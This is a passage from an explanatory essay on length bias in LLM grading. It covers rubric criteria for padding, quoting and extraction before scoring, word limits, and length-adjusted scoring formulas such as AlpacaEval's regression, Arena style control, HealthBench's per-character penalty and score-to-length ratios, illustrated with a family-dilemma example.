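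Padding still needs its own criterion, because a word count can't distinguish it from useful explanation. "Is too long" would penalise the long clear answer for its advice, so a better criterion is "contains a sentence that adds no reason, fact, condition or practical step". As a yes/no item, this would still flag long answers more often, because they have more sentences and one empty sentence is enough. If the grader quotes every empty sentence, a program can calculate what share of the answer is padding.

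The padding mark should stay separate from the reasoning mark. A survey of rubric methods, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes a similar system with separate items for adding and deducting points, which lets an evaluator distinguish a good answer that lost points from a bad one that earned partial credit. Penalising padding can also overcorrect. Some of the newer reward models in *One Bias After Another*, which were trained not to favour verbosity, preferred short wrong answers to correct ones. In the family example, "Don't tell her, it's none of your business" contains no padding, but the long, clear answer shouldn't score below it because of one redundant sentence.

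### Telling the grader what to ignore

An instruction to ignore length is easier to add than a new rubric, but there is little evidence that it works. The graders in *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) were given one, and longer interviews did very slightly worse, while longer individual turns had a stronger effect in the other direction. The paper concludes that the instruction is effective, but its regressions cover only gradings made with the instruction, so they can't show what it changed. More elaborate prompts can even have the opposite effect to the one intended, as the padding scores in *Judging the Judges* showed.

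Telling the grader about an answer's particular style may work better. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, rewrote 600 scientific ideas in various styles, such as verbose or overconfident, and made versions with weaker or stronger content. They trained a model to identify the style of each text and warn the grader not to reward it. The grader gave the idea with stronger content a higher score in 75.9% of pairs, up from 50.4% without the warning, but an index of how much style alone moved the scores fell only from 0.566 to 0.501.

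The warning therefore seems to have helped the grader notice content much more than it helped the grader ignore style. The index may also overstate the bias, because the instructions for the verbose version asked for more detail, some of which could have been useful.

### Quoting and extracting before scoring

Requiring the grader to quote its evidence makes each mark easier to check. Hong and colleagues do this in a method called RULERS. A model first turns a human rubric into a fixed checklist that is used for every answer. The grader marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites the supporting text, and a program checks the citation against the answer. A final step uses 200 human-scored examples to convert the results to the human scale.

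RULERS agreed with human scores better than the other methods in most settings, but the quotations may contribute little to that. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, removing the evidence step lowered agreement on the main essay set from 0.708 to 0.683, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement fell by between 0.02 and 0.05 on the other three sets, and none of the four drops is clearly larger than the statistical noise. The final conversion doesn't fully explain the result either, since applying it to overall marks raised their agreement on the main essay set only to 0.541.

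The better argument for quotations is that a person can check them quickly. For the criterion "states a position", the grader could quote "Yes, I would tell her" from the short clear answer, but would find no such sentence in the unclear ones. The program would catch an invented quotation, but it can't tell whether a real one supports the verdict. A lenient grader might quote "Honesty matters in families" as a position. The default prompt in *Autorubric* (2026), a toolkit for rubric grading, allows an answer to meet a criterion implicitly, through context or tone. For a clear stance, the evaluator should require an explicit statement.

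Extraction takes this further by hiding the original answer from the grader that assigns the marks. *ScalableRAG* (2026) uses two calls for factual questions. The first reduces a wordy response to its final answer, or reports that there isn't one, and the second marks only that. For the family question, the first call could fill in a short form:

| Field | Short clear | Long unclear |
|---|---|---|
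| Position | Tell her, once the debts are certain | None |
| Main reason | She could lose money through his decisions | None tied to a position |
| Main objection and reply | He may resent it, but her right to know matters more | None |
| What would change the advice | The debts turn out not to be real | None |

The second call's input excludes the answer's length, formatting and vocabulary. Each field is limited to one sentence so that the 14 considerations in the long, unclear answer don't reappear as a long list of reasons.

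Extraction calls for caution, though, because it gave weak results in Hong and colleagues' comparison, and reasons are harder to extract than a factual answer. A model may connect two statements that the answer did not, or turn a hint into a recommendation, and the second call would then credit the answer with the extractor's reasoning. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) uses a prompt for cybersecurity questions that forbids the grader to correct, infer or improve the answer while extracting it. An evaluator could copy that instruction and have people compare a sample of the forms with the original answers.

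### Setting a word limit

Setting a word limit for every answer removes most of the difference in length before grading begins. Because a word limit does not keep the stance clear, Radharapu and colleagues, who set a limit of 100 words, also had another copy of the model check that each answer kept to its assigned side.

A word limit doesn't remove the reward for coverage. An answer that only lists fourteen considerations, at seven words each, would take 98 words, so it would fit under a 100-word limit and still get 70% on the first rubric. Length can also matter within a narrow range, as it did when law professors compared answers of around 100 words.

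The prompt has to state the word limit, because cutting existing answers to 100 words would remove whatever came last, which could be the recommendation. The limit should also leave room for everything the rubric rewards. The short clear answer meets all four criteria of the second rubric in 64 words, so a limit of 100 to 150 words would be reasonable for this question, but a dilemma with several parties might need more. The results then apply only to short answers, since a model that reasons well in 100 words may ramble when it has no limit.

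### Questions with no official answer

A maths rubric can include the right answer, but graders of value questions have no comparable reference to keep their scores consistent. Lin's graders became much less consistent without the official answer, and *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) likewise found weak agreement between models and people on texts that are hard to score without reference information. Sample answers for each level of reasoning might help, provided they include both stances.

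Standard advice on writing rubrics can cause problems when the aim is to score reasoning. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) says that a criterion should contain everything the grader needs, so "mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa" is better than "mentions the capital of Canada". Applied to the family question, that rule would turn "states a position" into "recommends telling her", and graders would be scoring agreement with the rubric's writer. The paper also says to split any criterion that contains two requirements, but a grader can check "takes a position" and "gives a reason" separately without checking that the reason supports the position. Some of the requirements that disappeared from Zhu and Lazar's rewritten rubrics were links of this kind.

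*Rubricon* (2026) includes a useful test, which is to drop or downgrade a criterion if an answer could reach a valid result by another route and still fail it. For a value question, the other route is a well-argued answer for the opposite side:

> No, I would leave it to him for now. News like this should come from him, because hearing it from you could make her feel that everyone knew but her. She does have a right to know, so I would press him to tell her soon. If he refuses or keeps borrowing, I would tell her myself.

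This answer gets 10 out of 10 on the second rubric, the same as the short clear answer. On the five-item rubric from the beginning of the example, it gets 6 of the 12 points, while the short clear answer gets 11. That rubric gives 4 points for a recommendation either way, but two other items favor telling the sister and account for the whole difference. It gives 3 points for mentioning that the debts could fall on her, which is a reason to tell her, and 2 for checking the facts, which matters most to someone who is about to tell her.

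A neutral rubric does not remove the grader's own leanings. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), a model grader compared arguments that other models had made for and against their own prior beliefs. It rated the arguments against those beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Those arguments may have been better, but it would be surprising for one side to be so consistently better on all three counts, and a halo effect would produce the same pattern. An evaluator can check for this by writing equally well-reasoned answers for both sides of each question and comparing each pair's scores.

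## Adjusting scores for length

An evaluator can't always change the rubric or set a word limit, because the grades may already exist or the benchmark may belong to someone else. The remaining option is to calculate a length-adjusted score from the existing one. Published formulas predict the result at equal length, subtract a fixed amount per character, or divide the score by the length. These formulas can produce very different rankings of the same models.

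### Predicting the result at equal length

On AlpacaEval, the set of 805 instructions that Hu and colleagues later used, a model's win rate is the average probability that the grader prefers its answer to the baseline's. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the baseline answers and also did the grading. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Their regression is

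$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = (\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi_m \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x$$

Here $p$ is the probability that model $m$ beats the baseline $b$ on instruction $x$. The first term is the difference in strength between the two models. In the second term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference, and $\phi_m$ is how much the length difference matters for model $m$. The third term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others.

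The function tanh flattens out, so each extra word counts for less than the one before. As an invented example, suppose $\phi_m$ is 1 and the other terms are zero. A model then wins 68% of the time if its answer is one standard deviation longer, and 72% if it is two standard deviations longer.

To correct the win rate, the evaluator fits the equation, sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted probabilities over the instructions. In the invented example, both models drop to 50%. The corrected figure still has the properties of a win rate, since a model compared with itself gets 50%, and swapping the model and the baseline changes 60% to 40%.

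The method can estimate $\phi_m$ only if the length difference between the model's answers and the baseline's varies across instructions. If a model always wrote 200 words more than the baseline, the regression couldn't separate the effect of those words from the model's strength. It can also remove credit for useful detail, because it has no term for an answer's content.

To test the method, the researchers told models either to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information, or to give as much detail as possible. These are the win rates in percent, with the original figure before each arrow and the corrected one after it:

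| Model | Concise | Normal | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 15.8 | 9.2 → 19.3 | 12.8 → 22.0 |

Correcting for length shrank the gap in GPT-4 Turbo's win rate between concise and detailed answers from 41.4 points to 9.7, and Mixtral's gap almost vanished. But Claude's only fell from 15.2 points to 12.1, and GPT-3.5's grew slightly. The correction raised these weaker models' win rates, so their gaps did shrink relative to those rates. Asking Claude for more detail still raised its corrected win rate by two-thirds over the concise version. Some of that gain may be fair credit for information the concise answers left out.

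The correction also brought the ranking of 38 models closer to the one from human votes on Chatbot Arena, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement was just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.07). Human votes also favour longer answers, so the closer match is evidence that the grader had a stronger bias towards length than people did, but it doesn't show that the correction removed the bias entirely.

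### Style control on the Arena leaderboard

Chatbot Arena's own ranking has a similar correction, which LMSYS (2024) announced in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, start from the usual method, which gives each model a strength $\beta$ and predicts the winner from the difference between two strengths. They then add terms for style:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4$$

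The four $z$ terms compare the answers' length in tokens, headings, bold passages and lists. Before rescaling, the one for length is

$$z_1 = \frac{\ell_A - \ell_B}{\ell_A + \ell_B}$$

This measure expresses the difference in length as a proportion of the two answers' combined length. A 520-token answer against a 500-token one gives 0.02, while 40 tokens against 20 gives 0.33. For the question about the sister's debts, 300 words against 64 gives 0.65, about twice the 0.33 for 600 words against 300. If Du and colleagues are right that length matters most at the short end, this measure suits short answers better than a simple count of extra words.

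Unlike the AlpacaEval correction, style control uses one length coefficient for all models. Length was by far the most important of the four features. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place on hard prompts. Li and colleagues warn that a worked explanation of a reasoning problem, for example, can make an answer both longer and better.

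Arena's voters are people, so the correction estimates which model people would prefer if style were equal. It can't show whether a model grader reacts to length the same way. An Arena rank is ambiguous unless it's labeled as corrected or uncorrected. The introductory example in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the leaderboard's open-source code, calculates ratings from only the two models' names and the winner, so it doesn't correct for style. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and loading time, which could otherwise count against a slow model regardless of what it wrote.

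### A fixed penalty per character

These regressions need pairwise results. For rubric scores, OpenAI uses a simpler correction on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 clinical tasks written by physicians:

$$s_{\text{adj}} = s - 1.47 \times \frac{\ell - 2000}{500}$$

The score $s$ is out of 100, and $\ell$ is the length of the final answer in characters. A 2,000-character answer keeps its score, a 3,000-character one loses 2.94 points, and a 1,000-character one gains 2.94. *MDIA* (2026), a paper on a medical question-answering system, gives the same rate as 0.0000294 per character on a scale from 0 to 1, citing the appendix to OpenAI's paper on the benchmark.

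OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) presents the penalty partly as a guard against long answers that raise scores without making a model more useful. To set the rate, OpenAI ran several of its models at different verbosity settings and measured how the scores changed with length. The rates for the older versions of the benchmark are 2.99 points per 500 characters for HealthBench, 3.92 for HealthBench Hard and 0.20 for HealthBench Consensus.

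The penalty applies to each answer separately. *InclusionMed* (2026) cuts off only the final average at the ends of the scale. Because the formula is linear, adjusting each answer's score and then averaging gives the same result as adjusting the average score by the average length. Readers can therefore use the averages to check a published score or work out a missing length.

The table combines HealthBench Professional results from the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's text gives no average length, so the figure for Opus is the one its two scores imply:

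| Model | Raw score | Mean length | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 48.0 | 4,863 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.9 | 3,308 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2 | 3,818 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1 | 3,228 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.2 | 3,185 | 64.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.4 | about 6,600 | 59.8 |

Opus has the highest raw score but comes third after the adjustment. The GPT-5.5 card shows a larger change in rank on the original HealthBench. Of the five models listed, GPT-5.1 had the highest raw score (64.2) and the lowest adjusted score (50.9), because its answers averaged 4,222 characters.

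The comparison between companies is unreliable, because Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 as its grader and ran Opus 5 at maximum effort. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) tested both companies' models itself, without extended thinking. Its adjusted scores on HealthBench Professional, 59.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 57.8 for Opus 5, were close to the developers' own. But on HealthBench Hard it gave Sol 41.2, while OpenAI reported 33.1. This eight-point difference comes from the test conditions, not the length formula, and is larger than most of the adjustments in the table.

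The bonus for short answers can also be large. On HealthBench Hard, an empty answer with a raw score of zero would get 15.7 points, about half of GPT-5.4's adjusted score of 29.1. On HealthBench Professional, it would get 5.9. The bonus hardly matters for answers of 2,000 characters or more, but the short answers about the sister have only about 300.

### Fitting the penalty to a new benchmark

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, show how an evaluator can estimate a new rate. They asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max for concise, default and detailed answers to 406 clinical cases in Chinese. Of these, 284 stated the clinical question, and 122 gave a laboratory report and left the model to find the problem. DeepSeek's median answer grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters, and Qwen's from about 820 to 2,500.

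For each model and type of case, the researchers fitted a straight line through the average scores and lengths under the three prompts. The slopes, in points out of 100 per 1,000 characters, were:

| | Stated question | Laboratory report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.9 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 4.2 | 5.7 |

They averaged the four to get 5.75 points per 1,000 characters and used that rate to adjust the scores of ten models. An answer of median length for its type of case keeps its score. The ranking didn't change on the laboratory reports and changed a little on the other cases, where Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro lost second place to Kimi-K3.

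Zhao and colleagues point out that a prompt asking for detail changes an answer's content as well as its length, so the slope reflects both. They also estimated the slope from two models and applied it to ten, and they treat the adjusted scores as a sensitivity analysis, not as scores free of the influence of length. That caution seems right, because DeepSeek's slope was almost twice Qwen's on the cases with a stated question, so a different pair of models could have produced a noticeably different penalty. The slope also can't be applied to English answers, since a Chinese character usually carries more meaning than an English letter.

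Answers of a chosen length keep their scores. Lowering that length from 2,000 characters to 1,000 lowers every adjusted score by the same amount, so the order of the answers stays the same unless the formula stops some scores at zero. Changing the slope of the adjustment can change the order.

### Dividing by length

Chiu and colleagues use a ratio for MoReBench-Hard, the length-corrected version of their moral reasoning benchmark. They multiply a model's mean score by 1,000 and divide by its mean length in characters:

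$$s_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{1000\,\bar{s}}{\bar{\ell}}$$

Here are three invented models under this ratio and under the HealthBench Professional penalty:

| Model | Raw score | Mean length | Ratio | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 4,000 | 17.5 | 64.1 |
| B | 55 | 1,000 | 55.0 | 57.9 |
| C | 30 | 500 | 60.0 | 34.4 |

The penalty keeps the original order, but the ratio reverses it. C, the weakest model, ranks first because its answers are so short that they score the most per character, even though they meet less than a third of the rubric's requirements.

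The ratio is unfair to long answers because scores stop at 100 and so can't keep rising in proportion to length. A perfect 4,000-character answer gets a ratio of only 25. Even a perfect answer would need to be shorter than 1,667 characters to beat C. The first few sentences of an answer also tend to add the most to its score, since they usually contain the main point.

Extremely short answers get the highest ratios. On the Himalayan rubric, an answer of only "Turn back." would get at least the 6 points out of 51 for the two errors it avoids, or about 12 out of 100. A model that answered every such dilemma in ten characters would have a ratio of nearly 1,200. Real models don't do this, but brevity raises their ratios too. Claude Opus 4.1's thinking traces scored 19 points lower than Qwen3-235B's but had a higher ratio, 40 to 22, because they were less than half as long.

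A ratio of score to length can still usefully describe how much a model fits into a given space. Zhao and colleagues include a similar measure in one chart, next to the ordinary scores. The ratio works badly as the main ranking because readers want a good answer rather than the most points per character.

The length penalty also can't settle which of the invented models is better, because its slope comes from clinical answers. A and B would tie at a penalty of 2.5 points per 500 characters. The HealthBench Professional rate (1.47) is lower and puts A ahead, but the original HealthBench rate (2.99) would put B ahead by 61.0 to 58.0. Nobody has published a slope for short answers to value questions, and it would depend on the rubric. A rubric with 23 considerations probably rewards extra text much more than one with four criteria about reasoning.

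### Adjusting the answers about the sister

If the short answers have 300 characters and the long ones 1,500, their scores on the rubric with 20 considerations change as follows:

| Answer | Raw score | Ratio | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short clear | 25 | 83 | 30.0 |
| Short unclear | 20 | 67 | 25.0 |
| Long clear | 45 | 30 | 46.5 |
| Long unclear | 70 | 47 | 71.5 |

The penalty is far too small to help the short clear answer. The ratio ranks it first, but for the wrong reason, since it ranks the short unclear answer second and the long clear answer, which gives the asker the most practical help, last. Neither formula includes the stance or the reasoning, so neither can make up for a rubric that ignores them. An evaluator who wants the clear answers to rank highest has to change the rubric.

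### When to adjust and what to report

Adjusting for length makes sense when models choose their own length and a test with matched answers has shown that padding or restatement raises the grade. That test also gives a better estimate of the slope of grade on length than comparing answers to concise and detailed prompts. In the earlier invented figures, padding added 0.1 points and new considerations added 0.6. A correction for length bias should remove the 0.1. A slope from the prompt comparison would remove something closer to the 0.6, much of which is credit for content.

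A single slope can still be wrong for some answers. In the invented experiment with 100 questions, restating the reasons added 0.4 points to clear answers and 1.5 to unclear ones. Subtracting the average, 0.95, from every long answer would leave the long clear answers 0.55 points below their short versions and the long unclear answers 0.55 points above theirs, even though the long and short versions give the same reasons. The evaluator would need separate corrections for clear and unclear answers, and someone would first have to label each answer as one or the other.

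There is less reason to adjust when every answer had the same word limit, when the task calls for full coverage, or when the rubric already gives no credit for length. Both clear answers got full marks under the four-criterion rubric. Applying the HealthBench Professional penalty would put the long one 3.5 points behind the short one, introducing a bias towards brevity.

If an evaluator adjusts scores for length, it is best to publish the raw score, the adjusted score and the mean length, as OpenAI does, along with the slope and how it was estimated. Readers who care about thoroughness can then use the raw score, and others can apply a different slope. When the two scores rank the models differently, the evaluator can also give the slope at which the order changes, such as the 2.5 points per 500 characters for models A and B.

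Evaluators should also fix the formula before anyone sees the results. Otherwise they could try several slopes and keep the one that favours a preferred model. Zhao and colleagues settled their adjustment procedure before evaluating the models.

### Training towards an adjusted score

Developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks, so a length-adjusted score gives them a reason to shorten answers. MDIA's developers did this openly. They told the system to write 2,000 to 3,000 characters in most cases and never more than 4,000, and its average answer fell from 4,383 characters to 2,789. That reduction lowers the penalty by 4.7 points, so the adjusted score rises as long as the raw score falls by less than that.

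Among MDIA's 525 answers, those under 2,000 characters had the lowest average score, 0.47 out of 1, compared with 0.68 for those between 2,000 and 3,000. The developers say the shortest answers left out content that the rubric rewarded. The questions behind the short answers may also have been harder, but a model that kept cutting in this range would probably lose more points on the rubric than it saved by reducing the length penalty.

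OpenAI's models have also become briefer. Their average answer on the original HealthBench fell from 4,222 characters for GPT-5.1 to 1,760 for GPT-6 Astra. Much of the drop came before OpenAI began reporting adjusted scores in its system cards. According to Astra's system card, the prompts don't include the details of the length penalty, so models can't tailor their answers to those details by reading the prompt, but they may have learned to do so in training. The raw score also fell, from 64.2 to 56.9, while the adjusted score rose from 50.9 to 58.3, so the shorter answers may have left out content that the rubric lists. On HealthBench Professional, however, Astra wrote shorter answers than GPT-5.5 and had a higher raw score.

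The greater risk is to content that the rubric doesn't list. With a penalty of 1.47 points per 500 characters, a 100-character sentence lowers the score by about 0.3 points. If the sentence meets a criterion worth 2 points, the model should keep it. If it contains a useful warning that the rubric's writers didn't think of, it earns no points to offset even this small penalty, so training would tend to remove it.

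Training on the ratio would be much worse, because adding a sentence raises the ratio only if the sentence adds more score per character than the answer already averages. On the rubric with 20 considerations, "Tell her. She could lose money." mentions one of them in 31 characters, for a ratio of 161. That is almost twice the ratio of the short clear answer, even though this version omits the condition about checking the debts and the reply to the husband's resentment.

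Regression can create a similar incentive. On AlpacaEval, a developer could cut answers short wherever a model was doing badly. The losses would then correlate with short length, so the correction would wrongly attribute them to length and raise the model's win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues guard against this by slightly constraining the length coefficient, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model first.

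A developer using a length penalty could limit the problem by removing the bonus for answers shorter than the reference length. That length would have to suit the questions, since a reference of 2,000 characters would not penalize a padded 1,500-character answer about the sister. Before training on the adjusted score, the developer could also test it by deleting a necessary condition, such as "once you are sure the debts are real", from good answers and checking that the score goes down. If it goes up, the rubric needs a criterion for that condition.
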